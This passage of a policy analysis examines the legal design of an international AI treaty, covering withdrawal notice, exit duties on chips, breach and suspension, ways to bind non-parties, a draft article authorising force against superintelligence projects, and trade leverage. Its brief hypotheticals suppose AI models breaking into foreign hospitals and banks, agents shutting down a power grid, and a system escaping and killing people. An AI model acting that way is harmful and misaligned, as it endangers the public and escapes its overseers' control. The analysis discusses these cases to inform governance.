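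The treaty binds the state until its exit date, so the secret training would breach it, though the construction might not. But in every row the state could pass 10²⁴ FLOP within hours of leaving. A long notice period gives the state more time to build, which could leave the other parties worse off unless the treaty also freezes new construction and keeps inspectors on site.

Four months would be enough for the remaining parties to demand explanations, inspect suspicious sites, stop chip exports and impose sanctions. In twelve months, they could also pass new laws, strengthen the defences of hospitals and power grids, and try to negotiate the departing state's return. But the draft's Executive Council decides by consensus, and the United States or China would keep its seat until it left. Either could block measures against itself for the whole year, so drafters should suspend a departing state's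 vote on anything that concerns its exit.

### Exit duties in the draft by Scher and colleagues

Article XV of the draft is meant to prevent a departing state from using its chips for dangerous AI after it leaves. During the twelve months, the state must help the technical body and council members certify that it will be unable to develop, train or deploy dangerous AI systems. It must also permanently disable every chip cluster above the limit of 16 H100s, along with assets such as advanced chip-making equipment, or move them out of its territory to a place under council-approved control. The version of the treaty published on the website of If Anyone Builds It, a book arguing for a halt, imposes the same duties but has a single international agency supervise them.

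These duties appear to go beyond anything in earlier withdrawal clauses. The closest precedent is in nuclear trade. In 2009 the Security Council encouraged suppliers of nuclear equipment to reserve a right to demand it back if the buyer left the NPT. But a supplier has a much stronger claim to equipment it sold than a group of governments has to chips that a state made or bought for itself.

A state with a few large clusters and no chip industry might comply with a requirement to disable its AI chips on withdrawal if it valued trade with the other parties more than its data centres. The United States or China almost certainly would not. Either would lose both its capacity for frontier training and the chips that run permitted AI services for its companies and hospitals. Since it could keep those chips by remaining in the treaty, leaving and complying with the requirement would make it worse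 off than staying. A government that wanted to leave to train larger models would have no reason to disable the hardware it needed.

Scher and colleagues concede that barriers to withdrawal are difficult in practice, noting that sanctions did not stop North Korea's weapons programme. Their draft also leaves a state that has withdrawn open to the use of force, but it does not specify whether a withdrawal takes effect if the state has kept its chips. Drafters could make withdrawal conditional on certification, but then whoever controlled the certificate could keep a state in the treaty indefinitely.

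The exit duties are more useful as an early warning. If the treaty required the withdrawing state to stop new construction in the first week and disable a third of its covered chips by the end of the third month, a refusal would show the other parties that it meant to race, nine months before the exit date.

The authors mention three alternatives that depend less on the departing state's cooperation:

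- **Mutual kill switches:** American and Chinese officials would install devices in each other's large clusters, and either country could permanently shut down the other's.
- **Licences that need renewal:** New AI chips would have hardware locks and would stop working unless several parties kept approving their use.
- **Data centres in third countries:** The parties would put important AI infrastructure where a host government could seize or destroy it if its owner left.

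Renewable licences look the most promising, because the chips would stop without anyone entering the departing state. If licences lasted 30 days, all its locked chips would be idle within a month of the last renewal. But older chips would have no locks, and a state with its own chip industry could make new chips without locks. The partners could also refuse to renew licences because of an unrelated dispute over, say, Taiwan. A kill switch could be misused in the same way and would be more dangerous, since an error or a hacker could permanently destroy the hardware. Few governments would let their armed forces depend on chips that a rival could turn off.

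### Suspending the treaty when another party cheats

A party may want to stop complying quickly because a rival has already broken the treaty. Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties covers this case if the breach is material. It defines a material breach as either an unlawful repudiation of the treaty or the violation of a provision essential to its purpose (official British text, published by the foreign ministry, FCDO). If a treaty capped training at 10²⁴ FLOP, a secret run of 10²⁶ FLOP would qualify, but a late incident report probably would not.

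If only two states are parties, the victim of a material breach may end the treaty or suspend all or part of it. With more parties, Article 60 offers several responses:

- All the other parties can agree unanimously to suspend or end the treaty, either for the violator alone or for everyone.
- A party that the breach specially affects can suspend the treaty between itself and the violator.
- Any innocent party can suspend its own obligations if the breach radically changes every party's position.

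Lawyers usually illustrate the last rule with disarmament treaties. It would also suit a training cap, since each government accepts the cap because the others do. But the rule is dangerous because one violation could free every developer in the world from the cap, including those in countries that had no part in the breach.

Suspension can make a notice period meaningless, as it did with the INF Treaty, which banned intermediate-range missiles. The United States accused Russia of breaking the treaty, which Russia denied. On 2 February 2019 the United States suspended its obligations and gave six months' notice of withdrawal, and Russia announced its own suspension the same day. The treaty formally lasted until 2 August, but neither side was observing it. In March the Pentagon said it would start making parts for missiles that the treaty prohibited, and on 18 August the United States tested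 such a missile.

An AI treaty would also need a fast response to cheating. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Gan (2026) models two countries that pause frontier development, with the follower six months behind the leader. If the follower secretly resumed work at the start of the pause, it would take 12 months to reach the leader's frozen position. But computing power keeps growing during the pause, doubling every six months in this scenario, so the same secret effort would take only 5.74 months if it began after 24 months. If the leader could respond only by withdrawing, a four-month notice period would leave it eight months to detect cheating that began at the start of the pause, but less than two months to detect cheating that began at the end of the second year. A 12-month notice period would leave it no time in either case. These figures are illustrative, not estimates of real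 national capabilities.

The default procedure for suspension may also be too slow. Article 65 imposes the same three-month wait as for a claim of changed circumstances, except in cases of special urgency. Article 60 lets drafters write their own rules on breach instead. They could require the technical body to report on an alleged violation within two weeks, but the accused state would have to be excluded from any vote on the finding. If a breach were confirmed, the injured parties could raise their own training limits in proportion to it. This would deny the violator its advantage while keeping testing and incident reporting in place.

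Each party's notice period runs separately, so a state that withdraws in response to a rival stays bound after the rival has left. If China gave notice on 1 January and the United States followed on 1 March, the United States would be bound for two months longer. Drafters could let the second state leave on the same date as the first, which would reassure both but make it easier for the agreement to collapse.

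### What a state still owes after it leaves

Under Article 70 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, withdrawal ends a state's duties only from the exit date, so the state still owes whatever was already due. It also remains responsible for earlier breaches, as the Security Council affirmed for the NPT in 2009.

Suppose an AI treaty requires states to report break-ins by AI models within 24 hours, and one state leaves the treaty on 1 July. If it had learned on 29 June that a domestic company's model had broken into a foreign hospital's computer systems, it would still owe that report in July. It would not have to report a break-in that happened on 2 July, even by the same model. It is less clear whether its inspectors would still have to protect the training code they had seen in other countries.

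Article 70 applies only if the treaty does not provide otherwise, so drafters can make chosen duties continue after a state withdraws. Under the Energy Charter Treaty, existing foreign investments keep their protection for 20 years after a state withdraws. Italy left in January 2016, and an oil company still brought a claim against it in 2017. An AI treaty could require a former party to protect secrets it learned through inspections, and to report incidents involving any model its companies trained while it was a party. These duties would be easier to accept than surrendering chips, because they would not prevent the state from developing AI.

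## What the law allows against states that do not join

An AI treaty cannot bind a state that never joined, or one that has left, without that state's consent, although a former member still owes any obligations it incurred while it was a party. Members that want to restrain an outsider therefore need another source of law, which could be the outsider's own written acceptance, customary international law, the existing duty to prevent serious harm across borders, or a binding decision of the UN Security Council. Article XII of the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues goes further and would let parties use force against any state that was developing superintelligence, whether or not that state had joined.

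### Written acceptance

Under Article 35 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty can impose an obligation on a state that is not a party only if the parties intend it to and that state expressly accepts the obligation in writing. Habitual compliance is not enough. In 1932 the Permanent Court of International Justice held that an article of the 1919 Treaty of Versailles on customs zones at the Swiss border bound Switzerland, which was not a party, only to the extent that Switzerland had accepted it.

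A government might dislike an Executive Council run by the United States and China but still want advanced chips for its data centres. It could agree by letter to the training cap and inspections without joining the treaty. Several small and medium-sized countries might do this if the members offered enough in return. A government that stayed out because it wanted to train larger models would have no reason to agree.

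Such a letter could be hard to revoke because, under Article 37, the obligation it creates ends only if both the parties and the third state consent, unless they have agreed otherwise. An outsider that had accepted the draft treaty's cap by letter might therefore be unable to leave without the parties' consent, even though a party could leave on twelve months' notice. The letter should include its own withdrawal terms to prevent this.

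Members can also offer rights to outsiders. Under Article 36 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a third state is presumed to assent to such a right, and a state that uses the right must meet its conditions. A treaty could entitle every country to warnings about AI incidents, provided the country keeps them confidential and reports its own incidents. That would draw some outsiders into the reporting system without a ratification vote.

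Article 52 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties makes a treaty void if a state concluded it because of an unlawful threat or use of force, so an acceptance obtained by threatening an airstrike would probably be void. The article doesn't mention economic pressure, so an acceptance given to escape chip controls would probably stand.

### Customary law

Article 38 of the Vienna Convention leaves open that a treaty rule may come to bind outsiders as custom. The International Court of Justice, or ICJ, set the test in its *North Sea Continental Shelf* judgment of 1969. Denmark and the Netherlands wanted to divide the seabed with West Germany by equidistance, a method that draws the boundary equally far from both coasts. The method came from a 1958 convention that West Germany had signed but not ratified. The court held that the rule had not become custom, and it looked for three things:

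- **A suitable rule:** The provision must be capable of serving as a general rule of law.
- **Consistent practice:** States must follow it extensively and almost uniformly, including the states whose interests it specially affects.
- **A sense of legal duty:** States must act as they do because they believe the law requires it.

A treaty rule can become customary law in a short time if state practice is strong enough. The court added that very widespread participation in the treaty might be sufficient by itself, provided that it included the states whose interests were specially affected.

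A cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would be unlikely to meet the first condition, because the treaty's council could change the number at any time. A general duty to test dangerous models before release would be more likely to meet it. For the second condition, the specially affected states would surely include the United States and China. If either stayed out and kept training larger models, no custom against training them could form.

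The third condition is the hardest to meet. Denmark and the Netherlands cited some fifteen boundaries drawn by equidistance. The ICJ discounted them because over half of the states concerned were, or soon became, parties to the convention and were presumably applying it, while the others could have had their own reasons for using equidistance. By the same reasoning, each state that joins an AI treaty leaves one fewer outsider whose conduct could help prove a custom. Political commitments such as the Bletchley Declaration do not help much either, because a government that tests models under a pledge it regards as non-binding is not showing that it feels legally obliged to test them.

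Drafters can make it more likely that a treaty rule becomes customary law, which can bind states that do not join. In the North Sea Continental Shelf cases, the International Court of Justice held that the equidistance rule in the 1958 Convention on the Continental Shelf had not become customary law, partly because the convention allowed reservations to the rule and made it secondary to a duty to reach agreement. An AI treaty could forbid reservations to its testing duty and state that duty without exceptions.

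A state that openly objects while a rule of customary international law is forming, and keeps objecting, is not bound by it. American lawyers would cite statements like Trump's declaration against "globalist regulation" as evidence of such an objection. The United States does accept some customary rules from treaties it has not joined. It never ratified the 1982 convention on the law of the sea, but since 1983 it has treated most of the navigation rules as binding, largely because they suit its navy. A custom of testing models might form over a decade or more if the leading developers' governments found it equally convenient, but a custom against large training runs is very unlikely.

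### The duty to prevent cross-border harm

One relevant rule of customary law already exists. *Due regard for future generations* traces it to *Corfu Channel* (1949), a case about mines in Albanian waters that damaged two British warships and killed 44 sailors. The court did not find that Albania had laid the mines, but held it responsible because it must have known about them and had given no warning.

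The International Law Commission restated the duty in 2001. According to UNIDIR's *Due diligence in early practice, the International Law Commission agenda and cyberspace*, a state must take "all appropriate measures" to prevent significant harm to other countries or at least to minimise the risk. This is a duty of effort, so a government that did what it reasonably could has not broken it merely because harm occurred.

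According to Völkerrechtsblog, the court said in its 2025 advisory opinion on climate change that states must meet a stricter standard of conduct when harm is more probable and more serious, and that they may not disregard "plausible indications of potential risks". If the same standard applied to AI, a government with credible evidence that a domestic model could help someone start a pandemic would have to act before scientists had settled the question.

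It is unclear whether the duty applies. The opinion was about the environment, and the 2001 articles cover only harm through physical consequences, which a break-in at a foreign bank might not have. Lieber Institute's *The ICJ Advisory Opinion on Climate Change and Cyber Operations* quotes a 2021 law review article that describes a much weaker duty in cyberspace, with no obligation to monitor or prevent, a high threshold of harm and a strict requirement of knowledge. The International Law Commission took up the general subject in 2025. In her first report, in April 2026, its special rapporteur, Penelope Ridings, acknowledged a lack of clarity.

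Suppose a company in a non-party state is testing AI agents, and the agents shut down part of a neighbouring state's power grid. If this is the first sign of trouble, the neighbour will struggle to show that the company's government knew of the danger. But if the treaty's technical body had warned that government about the same model a month earlier, and the government had done nothing, the neighbour would have a good claim. Members should therefore send warnings to non-parties even when they get none back. They should also publish general testing standards, which would help a court decide what precautions a careful government could have taken.

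This route is the only one of the four that needs no new agreement, but it gives members the least. It would not require an outsider to respect a training cap, admit inspectors or report to the treaty's technical body. It would also be hard to enforce in court, since neither the United States nor China accepts the ICJ's compulsory jurisdiction. An injured state could take countermeasures, which means withholding something it owes the wrongdoer, but it could not use force.

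### A decision of the Security Council

The UN Security Council can bind states that have not joined any AI agreement. If it finds a threat to the peace under Article 39 of the UN Charter, it can order measures such as economic sanctions under Article 41, or resort to force under Article 42, in practice by authorising willing states to use it. *Terrorism and Weapons of Mass Destruction* (Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst, 2004) explains that these decisions bind every UN member and, under Article 103, override other treaties.

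Most such decisions deal with a particular crisis, but the UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540* (2004) imposed general duties on all states to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from non-state actors. States must not support such actors, must pass and enforce laws against their activities, and must control the relevant materials through accounting, physical protection, border checks and export rules. The Council asked for first reports within six months and set up a committee to examine them. The committee was meant to last two years at most, but the Council has since extended its mandate to 2032.

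A resolution on frontier AI could follow the same pattern, requiring every state to prohibit unlicensed training above a threshold, keep a register of large chip clusters and report serious incidents. Drafters would have to change the definition of a non-state actor, which in Resolution 1540 is someone "not acting under the lawful authority of any State". Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst consider this wide enough to include ordinary companies, but it would exclude a developer with a licence from its government. An AI resolution that copied those words would cover a rogue start-up but not a national project, so it would also need to limit what governments may license.

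The UN Security Council would have little legal difficulty calling frontier AI a threat to the peace, as it did with the Ebola epidemic in 2014. Getting the votes would be much harder. A resolution needs nine of the fifteen votes and no veto from the five permanent members (the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France). The United States and China can therefore each block any rule aimed at themselves or at a friendly government.

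Other states would object too. During the 2004 debate, India asked who would "monitor the monitors", and Pakistan feared that the resolution could justify the use of force. Britain replied that any enforcement action would need a new decision. Governments that already suspect that AI safety rules keep technology from poorer countries would probably raise both objections again.

A Security Council resolution makes most sense after the United States and China have agreed on something between themselves. American and British diplomats discussed the first versions of Resolution 1540, then brought in the other permanent members and finally the rest of the Council. This took several months, much less than most treaties do. If the United States and China had already accepted a duty to report incidents, they might well want every other state to accept it too, and Russia would then be the member most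 likely to refuse. Such a resolution is unlikely at present because the United States holds that its dialogue with China must not move toward global governance.

A veto can also weaken a regime years after the Council creates it. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored sanctions on North Korea, which ended the panel's work. The resolution endorsing the Iran nuclear deal partly solved this problem. Under its terms, the old UN sanctions would return after a complaint unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, so a veto could not protect Iran. The sanctions returned in September 2025 over Russian and Chinese objections. An AI resolution could include the same rule, but any of the five permanent members could veto that resolution.

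### What Article XII would authorise

Article XII of the draft by Scher and colleagues applies when there is "credible evidence" that a state or another actor is developing superintelligence or is about to start. Except in emergencies, parties must first try measures such as economic sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council. If these fail, a party may take "Protective Actions", including sabotage by cyberattack, seizure of chip clusters and military strikes on AI hardware.

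Any single party could take these steps without prior approval. The action must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort, and it must stop once the threat is over. The party must publish its purpose, its targets and the conditions under which it will stop. It may not use the action as a pretext for annexation or regime change. It must minimise harm to civilians, but only "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements".

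The Executive Council reviews each action afterwards, but the United States or China could block a finding against itself. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, contains almost the same article but has a council of fifteen review actions by majority vote. The five permanent members of the Security Council have seats on it but no veto. This makes the review fairer, although it would still take place after any missile strike.

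The trigger is much broader than the word "superintelligence" suggests, because the draft treats any unauthorised training run above its limits as an attempt to build superintelligence. A company with a thousand chips could meet it after about a month of training, using a quarter of the compute that went into DeepSeek-R1, a model that people have used since early 2025. Proportionality ought to rule out bombing such a company, but the attacking state would be the first to judge whether its attack was proportionate. The wording also refers to non-parties acting "in violation of" the treaty's articles, but a state cannot violate articles it never accepted.

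### The authors' case for it

Scher and colleagues base the article on self-defence. They regard superintelligence anywhere as a threat to every state, and think it could develop so fast that a government that waited for an attack would respond too late. Article 51 of the UN Charter preserves the right of self-defence, and they argue that self-defence may require pre-emptive action in this case.

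They also argue that the threat of force would deter governments. A government that believes superintelligence would make it rich or dominant might ignore warnings about extinction, but it would be less likely to start a project that others were sure to destroy. They concede that similar agreements usually leave such threats unstated, but they would state this one openly so that nobody misjudges the consequences and so that the text can limit the force states might use anyway.

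The precedents cited are cases of states acting against other states' weapons programmes: UN sanctions on Iran, the Stuxnet software that wrecked Iranian centrifuges, Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, and the bombing of Iraq in 1998 after it obstructed weapons inspectors. These cases show that powerful governments will act, often with few consequences, but not that their actions were lawful. Only the UN sanctions clearly had the Security Council's authority. The United States and Britain justified the 1998 bombing under earlier Council resolutions, but Russia and China rejected that interpretation.

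### Whether the UN Charter allows it

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter prohibits the threat or use of force against another state. Sanctions and visa bans generally do not count as force, so most of Article XII's first steps raise no difficulty under it. Destroying a data centre with a missile is plainly force, and destroying its chips with software probably is too. The Tallinn Manual (2013), a guide to the law on cyber operations, classes Stuxnet as a use of force but records disagreement over whether it was an armed attack.

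The Charter's ban on force has two main exceptions: authorisation by the Security Council and self-defence under Article 51 "if an armed attack occurs". Many governments accept that a state may also act just before an attack. The traditional test, which comes from a dispute over a British raid on an American steamer in 1837, is that the need for self-defence must be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means". Some governments now read this more loosely. In 2017 the British attorney general said that one factor was whether there would be another opportunity to act.

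Even the looser reading assumes that somebody is planning an attack, but under Article XII a party could strike because another state "imminently intends to conduct activities" aimed at building superintelligence, even if that state wanted only to cure diseases or make money. If the system that state built escaped and killed people, the result could be worse than most wars, but it would be hard to call the training run an armed attack.

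Most legal authorities are against letting a state use preventive force on its own. In Congo's case against Uganda in 2005, the ICJ ruled that Article 51 of the UN Charter does not let a state use force to protect perceived security interests beyond the article's strict terms. A year earlier, a panel appointed by the UN Secretary-General had concluded that a state facing a distant threat should take its evidence to the Security Council, because allowing one state to strike preventively would allow all of them to. When Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, claiming that Iraq would use it to make nuclear weapons, the Council unanimously condemned the attack.

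The legal case would be stronger if, for example, a hostile government announced that it would use superintelligence to disarm its rivals and was weeks from building it, because there would be a planned attack and little time left to stop it. But Article XII does not require hostile intent.

Article XII is meant to deter by declaring a readiness to use force. The ICJ said in its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons that such a declaration is an illegal threat if the use of force itself would be illegal. If the strikes Article XII describes would be unlawful, publishing it might breach Article 2(4) of the UN Charter even if no strike took place.

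### Who has agreed not to object

Paragraph 8 of Article XII bars parties from treating a proper Protective Action as aggression or retaliating against it. The clause can waive only the parties' own objections, so a non-party whose data centre was bombed could still treat the strike as an armed attack, defend itself and call on its allies.

The article has a stronger legal basis against a party, since a state can consent to the use of force on its own territory. The African Union's founding treaty lets the organisation intervene in a member state to stop genocide, war crimes or crimes against humanity, though it has never sent troops under that provision against a member's will. Such consent should end when a state leaves a treaty, but the draft would keep former parties subject to Protective Actions.

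Article XII could also endanger the rest of the treaty. Article 53 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties makes a treaty void if it conflicts with a peremptory norm, a rule so fundamental that states cannot agree to set it aside. The International Law Commission counts the ban on aggression among these norms. Supporters could reply that Article XII covers only self-defence and therefore doesn't conflict with the ban. If a court disagreed, the whole treaty would be void, including the training limits and the incident reports, because Article 44 of the Convention does not allow a court to remove only the conflicting provision.

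If Anyone Builds It acknowledges that its authors are "not well-versed in international law" and offers the text as an illustration for experts to revise. Article XII most needs their attention.

### Deterrence and the risk of escalation

Some supporters would accept a risk of war. In *Time* in March 2023, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later co-authored *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, wrote that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike and to run some risk of nuclear war. The argument depends on how dangerous the training run is. Suppose a run has a 10% chance of producing a system that kills everyone, and a strike has a 50% chance of preventing this. The strike then removes 5 percentage points of risk, which could justify a considerable chance of war. But Scher and colleagues set their cap low as a precaution, near the level of models already in use. Striking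 a run slightly above that cap would remove almost no risk of extinction, while the risk of war would be the same.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that even without a treaty, rivals would disrupt any state's attempt to dominate through AI, first by spying and cyberattacks and eventually by striking data centres. It compares the resulting standoff to nuclear deterrence. David Abecassis, who co-wrote the draft treaty, replied that this deterrent needed clearer red lines. A published compute threshold would be one such line.

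The RAND paper *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) criticises the comparison with nuclear deterrence, partly because an attack on a nuclear power's data centres could start a much larger war. The paper predates Article XII, but the objection applies directly to it. Non-parties able to build frontier AI are likely to be rich, nuclear-armed or allied to a nuclear power. The threat would be least credible and most dangerous against the United States or China, if either stayed out or left.

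Strikes can also lead a state to continue its programme in secret. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer (2011) found in *Revisiting Osirak* that Iraq responded to the Israeli attack by starting a larger, secret effort to build a bomb, but Syria did not rebuild the reactor that Israel destroyed in 2007. An AI developer could more easily continue in secret, as Iraq did, because a copy of the model's weights could survive in another building. A strike would be most useful early in a training run, against a country that could not replace its chips, but that is also when there would be the least evidence of danger.

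Drafters could leave out the authorisation of force, and members would still have the right of self-defence under the Charter. They could keep the graduated sanctions, the standard of evidence and the outside review. They could also require members to take evidence of a dangerous project to the Security Council, and have the United States and China promise not to veto action against a third state if the technical body had confirmed the evidence. If a member did use force and claimed self-defence, Article 51 of the Charter would require it to report to the Council immediately. Article XII requires only a public statement, which the member may delay until "security permits".

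| Route | Legal basis | Main obstacle | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written acceptance | Vienna Convention, Article 35 | The outsider has to agree | Switzerland and the Treaty of Versailles |
| Customary law | Vienna Convention, Article 38 | Needs matching practice by the United States and China, and a sense of legal duty | American acceptance of navigation rules in the law of the sea convention |
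| Duty to prevent cross-border harm | Existing custom | Unclear for software; no training cap or inspections | *Corfu Channel*, 1949 |
| Security Council decision | UN Charter, Chapter VII | Veto by any of the five permanent members | Resolution 1540 |
| Sanctions under Article XII | Each state's freedom to limit its dealings with others, subject to its trade treaties | The outsider may accept the cost | Sanctions on Iran |
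| Force against a party under Article XII | The party's advance consent | Consent ends on withdrawal; possible conflict with a peremptory norm | African Union's right to intervene, unused against a member's will |
| Force against a non-party under Article XII | UN Charter, Article 51, if an armed attack is under way or imminent | Training a model is not an armed attack; the target has waived nothing; risk of escalation | Osirak, 1981, condemned by the Security Council; strikes on Iran, June 2025, legality disputed |

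## Using trade, chips and market access to reach states outside

The parties to an AI treaty cannot bind a non-member state without its consent, but they can change what it gains or loses by staying out. They can ban trade with it, withhold AI chips and chip-making equipment, admit only those of its AI products that meet the treaty's rules, or reserve some benefits for members.

Some of these measures also limit what an outsider can do if it refuses to join. A tariff on its cars would only put pressure on its government, but a shortage of chips would also slow AI training there. Members who want to persuade an outsider must be willing to lift the measure once it complies, because a penalty that stays in force regardless gives it no reason to change its policy.

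### Trade measures in earlier agreements

Article 4 of the Montreal Protocol required parties to stop importing CFCs from non-parties by January 1990 and to stop exporting CFCs to them from January 1993. Later that year the import ban extended to products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators. A country outside the treaty could therefore lose its suppliers and its customers. South Korea, a large exporter of appliances and electronics, joined in 1992. Article 4 also let parties trade with a non-party that could show it was meeting the limits. Taiwan could not join, but it followed the rules to protect its trade.

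The parties to the Montreal Protocol also offered money. In 1990 they created a fund for developing countries with $160 million for its first three years, and promised another $80 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, and by 2009 every UN member was a party. Substitutes for CFCs were becoming available in the same years, so it is hard to tell how much the trade bans achieved on their own.

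The Chemical Weapons Convention has a narrower ban. Since 29 April 2000, its parties may not trade Schedule 2 chemicals, which are weapons ingredients with limited industrial uses, with non-parties. For chemicals that industry uses in large quantities, an exporter needs only a certificate from the importing government promising peaceful use. The prospect of these limits influenced the American debate on ratification in 1997, when chemical companies warned that they could lose up to $600 million a year in exports if the United States stayed out. But Egypt, Israel and North Korea are still not parties. They have stayed out for security reasons, which have outweighed the loss of some chemical imports.

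The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the anti-money-laundering body on which Trager models his standards organisation, put 15 jurisdictions on its first list of uncooperative countries in June 2000, including Israel, the Philippines and Russia. It later added eight more, and all 23 had changed their rules enough to come off the list by October 2006. Kida and Paetzold (2021), in an International Monetary Fund working paper, found that capital inflows fell by an average of 7.6% of GDP after a country was put on FATF's current grey list. But Iran and North Korea have spent years on the black list without meeting FATF's demands.

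In all three cases the measures worked best on governments that wanted to trade and could comply at modest cost.

### How large a penalty would have to be

In *Climate Clubs* (2015), the economist William Nordhaus proposed a club of countries that agree on a minimum carbon price and charge a uniform tariff on all imports from countries outside it. He modelled 15 regions, each of which joined if it expected to be better off inside. Without a tariff, no stable club made large cuts in emissions. At a carbon price of $25 a ton, a tariff of a few per cent brought in most regions, but at $100 a ton even a 10% tariff left many outside.

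In a simplified model, an outsider sells goods worth *X* to members each year and bears half the cost of a tariff at rate *t*, while joining would cost it a net amount *C* each year. It will join if ½*tX* is greater than *C*, so the tariff must exceed 2*C*/*X*. The figures in the table are invented.

| Outsider | Yearly exports to members | Net yearly cost of joining | Tariff above which it joins |
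|---|---|---|---|
| State A | $200 billion | $1 billion | 1% |
| State B | $100 billion | $2 billion | 4% |
| Large AI power | $1,000 billion | $200 billion | 40% |

With a 3% tariff, only State A joins at first. But if State B also sells goods worth $100 billion to State A, A's membership doubles the amount of B's trade that the tariff covers, and B will then join at any rate above 2%. A small club can grow this way if its founders buy enough from other states. The large AI power stays out unless members impose a tariff high enough to seriously damage their own economies too.

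The $200 billion in the last row stands for what its government thinks it would lose by accepting limits on training. The comparison with climate policy is weakest here. Nordhaus could estimate the cost of cutting emissions, which was a modest share of national income, but a government that expects AI to decide which country dominates the world may put no upper limit on what it would lose by accepting limits. Lee (2026), in *Why the U.S. and China can’t hit the brakes on AI*, points out that companies may put profits first, but an American president has to consider national survival.

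Nordhaus also wanted to change trade law to prohibit retaliation against the club. Large AI powers can retaliate, and China has done so effectively. In October 2025 it announced new export controls on rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. Trump and Xi agreed a truce on 30 October. In November China suspended those controls, and the United States suspended a rule that had extended its own export restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies.

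The club model also assumes that partial coverage is enough and that members can detect violations. Both assumptions are doubtful for frontier AI. A climate club that covers 90% of emissions gets most of the benefit it seeks, but a single state with a frontier developer could defeat a worldwide limit on training. Members can estimate a country's emissions from its fuel use, but they may not know that it has trained a forbidden model. The club model therefore suits duties that are cheap to carry out and easy to observe, such as testing models before release, much better than a cap on training compute.

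### Certifying whole countries

The most detailed plan for using trade in this way is in Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*. It would proceed as follows:

1. A group of states founds an International AI Organization and agrees on minimum standards. These might require licences for models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, for the companies that train them and for data centres with more than 1,000 AI chips.
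2. Each state writes the standards into its own law and enforces them against its companies. A state without enough experts can ask the organisation to monitor companies on its behalf.
3. The organisation examines the state's laws and its capacity to enforce them. If both are adequate, it certifies the state. It does not certify individual companies or models.
4. Members ban imports of products whose supply chains include AI from uncertified states. They can also stop exporting chips and other AI inputs to those states.
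5. If the founders choose the stricter version, a state must enforce these bans to keep its own certificate.

The stricter version addresses a common problem with sanctions, which is that each government would prefer others to bear the cost. If Japan kept selling chip-making materials to an uncertified state, it would risk its own certificate and its companies' access to members' markets. An important member might still leave, however, and Trager and colleagues warn that losing a few key markets could set off a cascade in which the stricter agreement fell back to the weaker one or collapsed.

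One proposal for exports is to copy the groups of governments that control sales of missile and nuclear technology. Under a "no undercut" policy, if one member refuses a sale, the others do not make it either. This would matter a great deal for AI chips, because a state outside the agreement needs only one willing supplier.

The ban on imports would be harder to enforce. A customs officer can find CFCs in a refrigerator but cannot tell whether its designer used an uncertified AI model. The parties to the Montreal Protocol considered restricting products made with CFCs but not containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with CFC solvents, and decided in 1993 that this was not feasible. An AI ban would be more practical if it covered only AI models, cloud services and products that run a model directly. Even then, it would not cover military and intelligence systems, which the plan excludes.

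In *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, Trager, Kreps and Harack suggested that a partial consensus among a few major players might be enough to start their plan. They hoped a global summit would begin the process and that governments would settle the organisation's structure within six months. The Bletchley summit met about two months after the paper came out but produced only a declaration, and governments have still not founded a certification body.

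Trager's December 2026 proposal for a standards body revives the idea and gives more attention to exports. It lists what particular countries could withhold from a state that failed to meet the standards: lithography machines from the Netherlands, optical equipment from Germany, memory from South Korea, and chip-making materials from Japan and Taiwan. Wagman also prefers finance to nuclear arms control as a model, because private companies develop AI on commercial infrastructure that is already spread around the world. But exclusion is a stronger threat in finance, because almost every bank with international business needs access to dollars, whereas a country with its own models and chips may not need to buy either from a certified state.

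### Access to the markets of middle powers

Countries without leading AI developers could use access to their markets as leverage. In October 2026 Gordon LaForge and Robert C. Orr proposed in Project Syndicate that middle powers make access to their combined markets conditional on independent audits and pre-deployment testing. *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026), PYMNTS's summary of the article, lists India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the EU's member states as possible participants. Participants would also share testing facilities and set up common systems for reporting incidents. LaForge and Orr want them to prepare a joint agenda for the AI summit in Geneva in June 2027.

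The condition would apply directly to foreign companies and affect their governments only indirectly. Suppose an American developer earns $10 billion a year in these markets, and the tests and audits for a new model cost $100 million. It would probably pay, and once it was doing the tests, it would have less reason to lobby against an American law requiring them. It would be much less likely to cancel the model, since it could then lose customers everywhere.

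A coalition of buyers would have some support to build on. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) describes all the signatories of the Finland–Norway call as arguably middle powers, and notes that Britain, which did not sign, will put AI at the centre of its G20 presidency in 2027. But the signatories asked for testing without promising to exclude anyone who refused it, and exclusion would require them to give something up.

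Leicht, in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, considers it unrealistic for middle powers to seek leverage over frontier developers and thinks safety advocates in these countries should work on deploying AI well. A policy adviser expressed a similar doubt at a meeting in Ottawa in June 2026, saying that "nothing would happen" if Canada's prime minister called for a pause in AI development, because Canada lacked the necessary chips (BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails*). But the adviser saw this as a reason to build a coalition, and another participant said that many employees of the American developers wanted middle powers to act.

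Two problems seem especially serious. The first is that coalition members may depend on the products they would be threatening to exclude. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser 2026) recounts that in June 2026 two of the most capable American models went offline worldwide for 18 days because of the US government. *The Moonshot* (Leicht 2026) reports that the government had used export controls to shut down one of them, Fable 5, for domestic cybersecurity reasons and had barely considered the effect on allies. A country that had built hospital or banking software on these models could hardly threaten to block them for long.

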